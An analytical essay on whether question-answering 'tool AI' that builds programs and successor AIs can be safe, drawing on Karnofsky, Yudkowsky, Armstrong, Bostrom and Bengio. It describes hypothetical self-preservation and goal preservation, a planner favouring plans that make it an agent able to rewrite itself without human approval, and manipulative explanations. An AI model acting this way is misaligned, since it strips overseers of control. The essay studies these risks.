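# Can a Non-Agentic AI That Builds Tools and Agents Be Safe Without Solving Alignment?

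## Tools, agents and AI that builds other AI

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that computes results and reports them for people to use, but takes no actions of its own. Some AI safety researchers see it as a way around the unsolved problem of giving a powerful AI goals that match what people want. They hope that if the AI never acts, its goals will matter much less, and that perhaps it needs none. But suppose a user asks a question-answering system to write the program for a better assistant. The system prints several thousand lines of code, which the user runs without fully reading or understanding them. The system has only printed text, as it does for every question. But the user is now running a second AI, designed by the first, that may send email, spend money and write programs itself.

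The request for a better assistant is close to what AI companies already want. Rob Wiblin writes, in the introduction to an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that the leading companies are trying to have their current models design the next ones as soon as possible. Bengio's own group wants help with the same job from its proposed Scientist AI, a question-answering system without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list building even smarter AI more safely among its three main uses, because they think the job is particularly dangerous to attempt with AI that acts for itself. Proponents of non-acting AI therefore want to use it for the same task that critics raise as a problem.

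### The terms

The phrase "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used the example of Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, adds the condition that a tool AI lacks any goal-seeking behaviour. It is safer to treat not acting and not having goals as separate properties, because whether a system has goals is much harder to see than whether it acts, which anyone can tell from its outputs.

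The word "oracle", which means an AI that only answers questions, has the same problem. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that an oracle might be a non-agentic tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering. A user who sees only the answers could have trouble telling which kind it is.

Question-answering systems also differ in how they arrive at an answer. A planner searches possible plans, scores each by its predicted outcome and reports the best. A predictor gives probabilities for statements about the world, such as "this program will delete the user's files". If a user asks for a better assistant, a planner returns the design with the highest score. A predictor returns only the probability that a given design would work, so someone or something else has to come up with the designs.

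Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition and adopts one from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which agents perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions in several domains with limited external control. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) tries to describe agency separately from intelligence. It measures how rigidly a system holds its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first approach fails. By that measure, a highly intelligent programming system that stops to ask about every doubtful point may have much less agency than an unintelligent one that never gives up.

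Developers often run a model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools such as a web browser. A scaffold can turn a system that only answers questions into part of a system that acts.

A builder is an AI whose task is to produce tools, programs or other AI systems, including new versions of itself, and whatever it makes is its product. Self-modification is any change to an AI's own code, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) or tools that comes from its own output, even if a person makes the change. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum thread on the tool idea, pointed out that a tool could print a rewrite of its own program but that humans would have to install it. That step gives people a real chance to catch a problem, but the change still counts as self-modification because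 its content comes from the AI.

Alignment means making an AI's goals, or the effects it aims at, match what its developers and users intend. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a misaligned system as one whose outputs systematically steer decisions toward outcomes its developers and users did not intend, so even an AI that only prints text can be misaligned.

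### Agency by degrees

Bengio's group wants to take agency out of a system, so it needs to tell how much is left, and a yes-or-no definition of "agent" is of limited use for that. Its account rests on three properties, or "pillars", and a system can have more or less of each. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest version.

A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that even an AI in a sealed computer has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it.

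Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. The group contrasts this with a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, trained by log likelihood. The classifier's score on each example is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category. Every category counts equally, so the score favours only being right. If developers gave one category double weight, the classifier would, on this account, have a preference. A language model that has only learned to match the distribution of human text lacks goal-directedness, like the equally weighted classifier. But developers can easily add it by training the model to follow instructions, by reinforcement learning (training through reward), or by a scaffold that writes a goal into the model's input.

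Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

A system counts as agentic "to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars", and the practical claim is that removing any one of them substantially lowers the risk. For example, a very intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The 2025 paper had made the stronger claim that an AI needs all three to pose a danger of escaping human control.

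The AI that builds the better assistant has to score high on intelligence. It must know programming, predict what the code will do when it runs, and understand a fair amount about what people want from an assistant.

An AI that builds programs can bring about much more than one that makes predictions, even if both only put text on a screen. The 2025 paper attributes the Scientist AI's low affordances partly to the fact that each query has a single correct probability, given the system's model of the world, so in the ideal case the system has no freedom in what it outputs. A request for a program, by contrast, could be satisfied by a vast number of programs that differ in ways the user will never check, and something inside the builder determines which one it produces. If the user runs whatever appears, the builder's output can affect anything the program can affect.

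Goal-directedness is harder to judge than the other pillars because it depends mostly on how the builder was trained rather than on the request. If developers reward a builder according to how well its assistants perform in use, they select for preferences about what happens in the world. A builder that learned from a fixed set of human-written programs and text had no such reward, but the people who wrote the text had goals, and Bengio's group treats imitation of people as another way for an AI to acquire goals. A planner ranks outcomes as a chess engine does, so on the three-pillar account it seems to be goal-directed even if it only prints the winning plan. Karnofsky would resist describing a tool that way.

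Some readers think the line between agents and non-agents is too sharp. In a forum discussion of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter imagined an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. The commenter argued that it becomes a chess-playing agent once someone labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", even though the model hasn't changed. Another commenter replied that training methods fall on a spectrum. A system at one end takes many actions a second and learns from a company's stock price over several years. A system at the other end is scored directly on its outputs and never on their effects. In this commenter's view, a dangerous agent becomes more likely as the training signal depends more on outcomes, the time horizon lengthens and the feedback loop with the world tightens. The first commenter accepted the spectrum but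 still thought the paper had overstated the distinction.

The chess example is a strong objection to judging a system's safety by whether it is called a tool or an agent. It is a weaker objection to treating agency as a matter of degree. Such an account includes a system's affordances, and connecting the classifier to a board adds new ones. The classifier also already had a preference for winning, which it acquired from its training labels, because a "good" move is one that helps to win. An AI that learns to rate programs as better or worse assistants could acquire a preference in the same way.

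### Instrumental goals

Much of the worry about goals rests on an argument about instrumental goals, which are things worth having for almost any final goal, such as resources or continued operation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, summarised the result, which is that a goal-seeking system will tend to build a model of how it works and improve itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later used chess to make the case for self-protection, arguing that a machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is switched off, so it should try to stay on. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general thesis that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent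 agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one, for any agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Another is keeping one's final goals unchanged, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Bostrom thinks this second aim is in a sense more fundamental than survival, particularly for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies.

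Both arguments start from a system that already has goals. Karnofsky complained of this in 2012, and the passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes the introduction to Omohundro's paper, which defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Anyone applying the argument to a question-answering builder therefore has to show first that the builder has goals. Even for systems that do, the strength of the conclusion is open to dispute. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, finds strong evidence that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, but distinguishes this from the stronger claim that it very likely would.

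If a builder does have goals, though, its job makes them unusually easy to pursue. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that an AI might preserve itself by creating improved variants that share its goals, because the "self" worth preserving could simply be a set of goals. A builder of assistants has an opportunity to do this whenever it is asked to build one, while an agent with some other job would have to find an opportunity.

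### Four questions

Arguments over requests like the one for a better assistant tend to slide between four questions:

- Does the builder itself pursue goals?
- Are its products safe?
- Do the builder, its products and users who do whatever the output recommends together behave as an agent?
- Does making the builder safe take the same knowledge as aligning an agent?

A design can pass on one of these and fail on another.

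A builder with no goals can still write a program that has them, and that program may be unsafe. For example, a user might ask for an assistant that will raise their income, and the builder might supply one that does so by fraud. The user took honesty for granted and left it out of the request, and the program pursues the request as written. The builder may also make a mistake. Bengio and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that their safety argument concerns goals arising inside the predictor, and that it leaves out honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse. Conversely, a builder with objectionable goals will probably deliver a working pocket calculator if asked for one, because a program that small leaves little room for anything else and people can check it.

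The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn a system without goals into an agent, even by accident. The user's scaffold repeatedly prompts the model for what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the new observations in the next prompt. The model only answers, but the loop as a whole pursues the user's goal and adjusts when something goes wrong. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its guarantees about the predictor do not rule out putting that predictor inside an agentic system.

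A commenter in the thread on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that an oracle doesn't become an agent just because people act on its answers. An agent's outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, so they have to change if the people receiving them plan to respond differently. An oracle's answers depend instead on a criterion such as truth, which takes no account of what anyone does next (the commenter set aside self-fulfilling predictions). This is a good test, and a predictor built to specification passes it. It is less reassuring for an AI that builds programs, because no criterion of truth picks out the right program, and whether a program makes a better assistant depends on what happens when somebody runs it. Another commenter raised a similar case, in which people ask the oracle what code to put into a robot and then use its answer. Nobody in the thread settled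 whether an oracle that learned only to be truthful could still push the world in some direction when people use it so directly.

The remaining question is whether making such a builder safe requires the same knowledge as aligning an agent. The approach's value to its supporters partly depends on the answer. According to LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky by listing ways in which tool AI runs into similar difficulties of technical specification and safety. The request for a better assistant suggests why. Whoever or whatever compares the candidate programs needs a measure of what users want, and a measure that holds up under a powerful search for high scores is a large part of what alignment researchers are looking for. But some of the knowledge needed to make a builder safe may be different, such as how to train a system to give well-calibrated probabilities or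 how to test a program before anyone relies on it. The overlap could be partial or complete. If it is complete, a team might succeed in making a builder that has no goals and makes safe products, but only after learning how to align an agent, so building the tool first would have saved no work.

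## Karnofsky's tool AI and its plan for supervised self-improvement

Karnofsky developed the idea of tool AI while deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted researchers to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, a powerful agent whose goals fit well enough with what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on such an agent, even after a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design. Nobody would have tested the theory first, and he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback. With a tool, people could review each plan and reject it before anyone acted on it.

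### From a route planner to a general planner

In Karnofsky's Google Maps example, a user who dislikes a route can change the settings and try again. He generalised this into a pair of two-step programs. The tool uses a set of data to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, then summarises the calculation for the user, including other actions that score well. The agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step after it, they can replace "execute" with "report", and Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software. He considered it a category error to describe the resulting program as wanting anything.

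He had already sketched the program a year earlier, in an email exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, supported the institute and doubted that the tool would be safe. If a user asks for a better assistant, Karnofsky's program runs like this:

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the request into a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand requests about as well as a person does.
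2. A loop goes through `all_possible_actions`, a fixed list. For this request, the list would include running each of the programs that might serve as the assistant.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` estimates the outcome from a fixed body of data, larger than any human could process.
4. The utility function scores the predicted outcome. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the action as `leading_action`.
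5. When the loop ends, `report(leading_action)` displays the winner, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and different assumptions.

The loop finds and prints the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *D* is the data, *f* is the prediction function and *U* is the utility function.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers could not. He expected it to predict the way humans do, but on better hardware. Tallinn replied that the prediction function was the part that worried him. A function that predicts well in every domain is already a general intelligence, so he called it "a rug" with all the potential problems underneath. He asked what would prevent harmful side effects while such a system worked on a very hard question, such as a famous problem in mathematics. Karnofsky answered that a program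 comparing several actions has to estimate the consequences of each without performing it. He said he could not see how calculating a formula from fixed data would interfere with the world.

That answer works for the program as he wrote it. It is less convincing for a prediction function that nobody has specified, particularly if developers obtain it by training, which can produce goals they never wrote down. It is also unclear what the function predicts. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that it might estimate what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program only prints it. These outcomes can differ a lot if the user reacts badly to the printout.

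Both men thought the tool could do harm. Karnofsky called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He claimed only that the danger came from the user, and that research on Friendly goals would do little about it.

### Self-improvement that stops

Many of the people Karnofsky talked to expected powerful AI to arise by rewriting its own code and to be an agent. Karnofsky rejected both ideas. He argued that developers could put a tool through a self-improvement process that ends after a set number of rounds, or once the tool reaches a set level of intelligence, and that the result would be a new tool.

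The 2012 essay doesn't explain further how this would work, but the emails describe two versions. In the first, developers ask the tool how to improve it and consider its suggestions as they would consider a route, or they write specialised programs that repeatedly improve particular parts. The second is what Karnofsky said he would do if he were greedy and owned such a machine. He would have a program modify the prediction function and then calculate a plan for taking over the world. The program would repeat both steps until the plan was fast enough and the confidence high enough, then display the plan.

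The greedy owner's loop ends in a report, as Karnofsky promised. But the confidence in the plan comes from the prediction function that the loop has just changed, so a modification that only made the function overconfident would pass the test. Limiting the number of rounds has a similar weakness, because it restricts how many changes the program makes but not what they are. Whether the last version is still a tool depends on somebody checking the changes. In the supervised version, people do check each change, provided they can understand it.

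Karnofsky saw a different obstacle, which was that a program trying to improve its own general intelligence needs some way to score possible modifications. A chess program can score them by playing huge numbers of simulated games, but nobody has a simulation of the whole world. He suspected that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to write such a scoring method could build the powerful AI directly. He concluded that useful self-improvement would arrive late and that nobody would need it, since a tool capable of rewriting itself could probably already cure diseases or design weapons, and its owner would ask for those first.

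Tallinn thought developers would ask the tool for better code almost immediately, because software teams are always looking for programming talent and programmers already use compilers to compile the compilers' own code. He added that the tool would not have to rewrite itself, because programming another AI might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky expected developers to use the tool only in ways that were clearly safe. Tallinn's view of what developers want has held up better, since the leading companies now hope, as Wiblin noted, to have their models design the next ones.

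By the end, Tallinn took Karnofsky to be more than 99% confident that, barring some other catastrophe, the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, would have no harmful side effects, and would never be used to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn's own confidence was below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said Tallinn's description of his position was not exactly right but might be close enough.

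One participant in the 2012 forum debate preferred to think of tool AI as a collection of narrow programs, each good at one type of question, with another program to choose between them. The commenter would have welcomed an AI that could write the narrow programs itself, but noted that it would have to understand the questions first, which takes general intelligence. Karnofsky had made a similar point to Tallinn, saying that a computer that can write a general AI better than people can is probably a general AI already. He found this reassuring because it meant that the tool would be useful before it could improve itself. But it also means that nobody can rely on narrowness to keep a builder safe if it can design a better assistant from scratch. Whatever makes such a builder safe has to work for a general intelligence.

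### Whether an AI needs goals in order to think

Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, had criticised question-answering AI some years before Karnofsky's essay. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn and which methods to try, and find one good answer among a vast number of possible ones. A goal of answering questions therefore produces subgoals, such as getting more information and improving its own code. He thought people overlook this because somebody who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything. He did not mind if others preferred a different word to "goal", but he was frightened of any process powerful enough to find such rare answers.

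Karnofsky found the passage vague and complained that it ignored ordinary software such as Google Maps, a tool that also picks one answer from a great many.

This is a good answer to the general claim. A search for a short route optimizes a property of the route, and it can be extremely powerful without the program preferring any state of the outside world. But Yudkowsky's list included things that a route planner doesn't do, such as deciding what information to acquire. Karnofsky dealt with that by keeping the data fixed. If more data would help, the tool would recommend collecting it and explain why. In June 2012, Yudkowsky took up the harder question of how capable an AI could be under such restrictions.

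### What the loop leaves out

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) called four components of the program "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they work. These components understand what the user wants, model the world, pick a plan without examining every possibility, and explain the plan to the user.

Yudkowsky began with the planning, because the loop tries all possible actions and no real planner can. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A standard method called A* search uses an estimate of the remaining distance to skip unpromising routes, and faster variants guarantee only that the result is within a known factor of the best. The route the user sees therefore depends on the search method as well as the request. Yudkowsky expected a general planner's answers to depend both on the user's criterion and on which plans its algorithms could easily generate.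 For the better assistant, the details of the search would determine which of the many adequate programs it displayed.

Yudkowsky's main example was the Rubik's Cube. It is easy to calculate exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a cube, but hard to find a short solution, because there is no perfect measure of how far apart two positions are. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. People got there by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing programs that search in ways a brain cannot. Running the human planning method on faster hardware would not have been enough to find those solutions. To outdo humanity on problems like this, a tool must therefore do original computer science and write its own code.

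This is the reply's most important argument about builders, because it implies that a strong planner would write programs even when the user asked only for a plan. Yudkowsky noted that people wrote such programs without modifying themselves, so the argument doesn't prove that the tool must rewrite its core. But self-modification in the broad sense includes changes to an AI's tools, such as writing a new solver and then relying on it. In Karnofsky's loop, people see only what `report` displays, after any such solver has already run.

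Explaining a tool's plans to its users also causes problems. The full reason for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, which no user can read. Developers might respond by scoring understandable plans higher. Yudkowsky warned that the program would then choose explanations by their effect on the user. He adapted an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will inevitably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

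Changing the score doesn't easily fix this. If the score rewards only accurate beliefs, it doesn't account for what an accurate report might lead someone to do. If it rewards only good outcomes, the tool may report something false because acting on it leads to an outcome that scores highly. If it rewards happiness, the tool may persuade people to take drugs.

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more exact proposal, based on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy and print it by a fixed procedure that does not depend on any utility function. A similar procedure would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, carry out the policy by other means, and repeat. They would automate more of the process only once they trusted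 it. The patient example, as stated, does not apply to this design, because the program does not choose its wording for its effect on the reader.

Yudkowsky mainly objected that nobody knows how to give AIXI a purpose in the outside world. AIXI maximises a function of its own sensory data, which it predicts with a huge mixture of programs whose internal representations mean nothing to its users. He also doubted that a superhuman planner could explain itself without considering which statements people would understand.

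Together they had identified a real trade-off. A fixed printing procedure cannot manipulate anyone, but it may print something that nobody can follow. Adapting the output to the reader makes it easier to follow, but the programmer then has to specify what counts as good understanding. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick its user holds for the fixed procedure, but an honest report of several thousand lines of unfamiliar code gives the user little protection.

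### Leaving self-modification out

In his reply, Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's design a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", although Karnofsky had allowed for some self-improvement. The reply does not discuss the idea of stopping self-improvement after a set number of rounds. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that anyone could build a smarter-than-human oracle without self-improvement. He wrote that anyone who did could avoid the problems that self-modification creates, but that "this eliminates only one dimension of the work".

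*Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes a powerful AI that runs on algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage comes from something like a very large cluster of computers. People continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. Such a design would make many safety problems much simpler, but the AI would lack whatever abilities self-improvement would have added.

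The article also warns that intending to build such a system is not enough. People cannot rewrite their brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic differently. An AI that would do better by thinking differently might likewise build aids outside itself, and supervisors might miss some of them. Yudkowsky's planner that writes a new solver for the Rubik's Cube would be one such case.

In a long comment under the article, a commenter, probably the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, disputes that self-modification deserves separate treatment. The commenter mentions having already argued that a few large improvements are enough to make earlier work on AI obsolete, an argument that appears in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from Christiano's blog. The commenter sees no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI systems doing AI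 design. If developers can control one year's systems, using them to help design the next year's should not make control much harder. And if an AI designs successors against its developers' wishes, they have already lost control of it.

The commenter does worry that AI might become very good at designing AI but remain much worse at making it controllable. Someone, probably Yudkowsky, replies that this is what to expect, citing Eurisko, a program that managed some self-improvement while its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control. The commenter grants that people can test whether a new system is more capable, while judging whether it is under control may require asking a human. But the commenter thinks it doesn't follow that AI would be no help with control.

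Christiano's essay gives a reason to think Karnofsky's limited number of rounds is realistic. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, so Christiano argues that developers should plan for tens of important changes at most. Yudkowsky had imagined far more in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where an oracle makes a billion self-modifications in a row and must remain an oracle after each one. Developers could also group small changes into batches and have earlier versions monitor later ones. A team of people could feasibly review ten batches carefully.

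The essay, however, starts from an AI that shares our values and estimates consequences as well as we do. Such an AI would judge a proposed successor on its merits, without a special theory of self-improvement. Karnofsky's tool has no values, so people would have to judge the successor themselves, and they would need honest and accurate predictions from the tool about what the successor would do. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, similarly treats self-improvement as a familiar problem, arguing that an AI able to improve itself has much the same reasons as people to fear the more capable result. This might make a goal-seeking AI cautious, but a tool without goals has no such reason and would provide a dangerous upgrade as readily as a safe one.

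So Karnofsky was right that self-improvement doesn't have to turn a tool into an agent. But his plan lacks a test, applied in each round, of whether the new version is still a tool, and stopping on time doesn't provide one.

### Similar expertise or the same solution

Karnofsky's most ambitious claim was that a tool could help so much with designing safe agents that it would make earlier work on Friendliness moot. Developers could see the tool's reasoning and safely test any utility function before giving it to an agent. For example, they might enter a candidate function and look at the plan that scores highest. A terrible function would produce a terrible plan on a screen, where it does no damage. This seems valuable even if the rest of the proposal fails, though it depends on people recognising a bad plan.

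Making earlier work moot is much harder. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an oracle able to give the code of an AI that always does the right thing must already contain a solution to the whole problem of Friendly AI. In 2012 he added that it was unclear how anyone could write a program they knew would answer such questions without already having the answers. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its moves in advance, but they understood exactly what kind of work it was doing and could tell from the rules of chess who had won. A tool could save researchers a great deal of effort on questions whose answers they can check, but they would need to know a lot about what people really want before they could trust its answer to that question.

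Yudkowsky concluded more broadly that a tool and an agent need nearly the same specialists. He wrote that thinking otherwise is like supposing that an expert who optimises sales for an orange company couldn't do it for a banana company. Both kinds of AI need a model of the world, and in both cases somebody has to define "the user" in terms of that model. He would recruit mostly the same team to build a planning oracle.

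This is a good argument for training specialists, and it refutes the idea that work on Friendly AI would be useless for tools. It does not show that a safe tool requires an aligned agent, or even the knowledge of how to build one. A tool can be a smaller problem for the same experts, because its utility function has to serve for only one request and a person can throw away a bad plan, whereas a Friendly agent's goals have to cover everything it might do, perhaps with nobody able to stop it. Asking a tool for the code of a perfect AI removes that advantage, because the answer has to contain everything the agent would need. Asking for a better assistant is an intermediate case. The tool needs a good idea of what people want from an assistant, which is a large part of human values but not all of them.

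How much this reduces the problem depends on the person who approves the plan. People often leave out human approval. Yudkowsky's examples of software that acts without asking anyone included the controls that adjust a car's fuel mix and programs that trade shares in microseconds. Even when a human does approve an AI's suggestion, it is uncertain how much safety that adds. Yudkowsky had tried to work this out precisely and admitted that he hadn't got very far.

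## A planner whose best plan is to turn itself into an agent

Karnofsky relied on people to reject a tool's bad plans. In *Tools versus agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2012) was more worried about the plans the tool would rank highest. A planner looks for the most effective way to use whatever its user has, including the superintelligent planner itself. Armstrong therefore expected the top plans for almost any goal to involve building a new AI with the same goal, or breaking the planner's restrictions. Even if developers ruled those out, plans would tend to work better if the planner oversaw them, so it would favour plans that bring the user back for more advice.

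Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, put the argument more simply. He assumes that a plan must be realistic and stay within the user's energy, money and social influence, so the best plans use these resources most efficiently. The AI is also a resource, uniquely effective at what it does, and it might be able to improve itself. So for most goals the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan is. This may not be obvious from the plan itself, which could create an agent as a side effect of a complicated scheme, copy the AI's software into an agent's design, or arrange for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice. If the user has asked for a better assistant, an obvious plan is to build it from the planner's own code.

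Karnofsky had complained that the argument about instrumental goals assumes a system that already has goals. Armstrong's argument requires only a goal from the user and a thorough search. One commenter on the 2014 post objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. Someone replied that the software might just be ranking plans by quality, with this one coming out on top. The reply seems logically right to me, since a system can rank a plan first without wanting to carry it out.

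### Searches that find what nobody had in mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom came to a similar worry by considering how people write AI software. In ordinary programming, a programmer has to understand a task well enough to spell out every step. With more advanced AI, the programmer can state a formal criterion of success and let the system search for a solution that meets it.

A very powerful search of this kind might satisfy the criterion in a way the user never intended. A user who follows the resulting plan, or builds the resulting device, gets the same outcome as if the AI had acted by itself. Bostrom also thought the system could do harm during the search, before it produced any output, whereas Armstrong's tool does harm only if somebody follows its plan. A sophisticated system may plan the search itself, including what data to gather and how to use its computers, and the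 best such plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the search.

Bostrom's examples include experiments in which evolutionary algorithms designed electronic circuits. One search had to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, a component that engineers would consider indispensable. The researchers at first concluded that the winning circuit should not work, but it was using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby personal computers, which it then amplified. Other evolved circuits could detect when someone was monitoring the board with an oscilloscope.

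These searches tested each design on a physical board, so nearby computers could affect the results. A search that scored designs in a simulation without those computers would not have found the radio. Karnofsky's program likewise scores plans with a prediction function and fixed data, so it has no obvious way to affect the world while it calculates. Bostrom's worry about the answer applies to both kinds of planner, but his worry about the search process is more serious for one that can rent computers or run experiments while it works.

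Bostrom concluded that the safety of a tool "may be illusory", because its search could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. He suggested that it might be better to build an agent on purpose, with its values in a known place where programmers can inspect them. This would require developers to find and read the agent's values, which is difficult with a trained neural network.

### A worked example

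A participant in the 2014 thread claimed it would be easy to set up a toy situation in which a tool's top plan is to become an agent, and that the real question was how far the result generalises. Another participant asked for details, but nobody in the thread gave any. A few numbers are enough to construct such a situation.

Suppose a charity has ten days to answer as many letters as possible and asks a planner how to do it. If the charity uses the planner as it is, the planner drafts replies, staff send them, and together they answer 10 letters a day. Alternatively, staff could spend three days turning the planner into an agent that reads and answers 25 letters a day by itself. The first plan answers 10 × 10 = 100 letters. The second answers none for three days, then 7 × 25 = 175 over the remaining seven. A planner that ranks plans by letters answered will rank the second plan first.

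With *T* days available, the totals are 10*T* and 25(*T* − 3), which are equal when *T* is 5. If the charity has fewer than 5 days, the rebuild is a waste of effort.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the task changes just after the rebuild, perhaps because letters start to arrive in another language. Staff could build an agent with a fixed design, which would manage only 5 letters a day on the new task. Or they could build one that remains open to alteration, which would lose a day to the change and then return to 25. Over the seven remaining days, the two designs compare as follows:

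| Design | Letters if the task stays the same | Letters if the task changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 × 25 = 175 | 7 × 5 = 35 | 105 |
| Alterable | 7 × 25 = 175 | 6 × 25 = 150 | 162.5 |

The alterable design answers 57.5 more letters on average. It would still lead by 112.5 to 105 if it took two days longer to build. Nobody told the planner to preserve the ability to modify itself. That ability scores well because the future is uncertain, so a planner that compares outcomes will favour designs that keep it.

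If staff can make the alteration in a day, the score is the same as if the agent makes it alone. But if staff need three days, the average falls to 137.5. The planner will then prefer an agent that can rewrite itself without waiting for them, so the most efficient plan takes control away from people.

Developers could subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that alters the planner. The rebuild originally scores 75 letters more than the direct plan, so with a penalty above 75, the direct plan would score higher.

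### What the result depends on

The rebuild wins the original comparison only under certain assumptions:

- The planner scores plans by what happens in the real world.
- The planner appears in its own model of the world.
- Changes to the planner are among the options it considers.
- The task lasts long enough to repay the cost of the change.
- Nothing in the score, and nobody reading the plan, rejects such changes.

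Commenters on Armstrong's posts challenged most of these, with some success.

Some useful questions don't require a score based on real outcomes. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed a system that only solves mathematical problems. It receives axioms and a statement, works in an idealised computing environment, and gets a higher score the sooner it finds a proof or disproof. It may rewrite its own code, but it knows nothing about the outside world and returns to its initial state after each problem. Another commenter replied that adding physics would make it much more useful, and adding enough knowledge about the earth and its people could make it very dangerous. A builder can work within these limits when someone can state exactly what a program must do, such as sort a list. But whether a program makes a better assistant depends on the people who use it, so a planner can't score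 it without predicting their behaviour.

Developers might instead leave the planner out of its own model of the world. A commenter on the 2014 post suggested that the ability to think about self-modification is part of what turns a tool into an agent, but warned that a tool without it might recommend a plan that accidentally destroys the tool. Another commenter gave an example of how even a little self-knowledge can cause trouble. A machine has two modules, each useful for only one type of problem. Told to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, it sells the other module on eBay and counts the money as a saving, although its owner may need that module tomorrow. The sale makes the machine less capable, so harmful self-modification isn't limited to plans that increase an AI's power.

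Removing the planner from the model helps less if the planner is a builder. The user could achieve much the same result by building a new AI from scratch, and a builder has to consider new AI systems because people ask it for them. One commenter thought that an AI would favor creating tools over agents, since agents are harder to predict even for another AI. This is a reasonable point, and a planner that took it into account would give agents a lower score, but it might still rank them above tools for a long or difficult task.

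#### Finite tasks

Limiting the task gives the planner less reason to turn itself into an agent, as the five-day break-even point shows. *Superintelligence 12*, another entry in the reading guide to Bostrom's book, notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make long-term investments in intelligence less valuable relative to working directly on the problem.

A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* argued that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop won't turn itself into an agent devoted to paperclips, because that agent would not stop. A reply distinguished between stopping the current algorithm and making sure that the AI's hardware and software have little effect afterwards, since a tool can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop.

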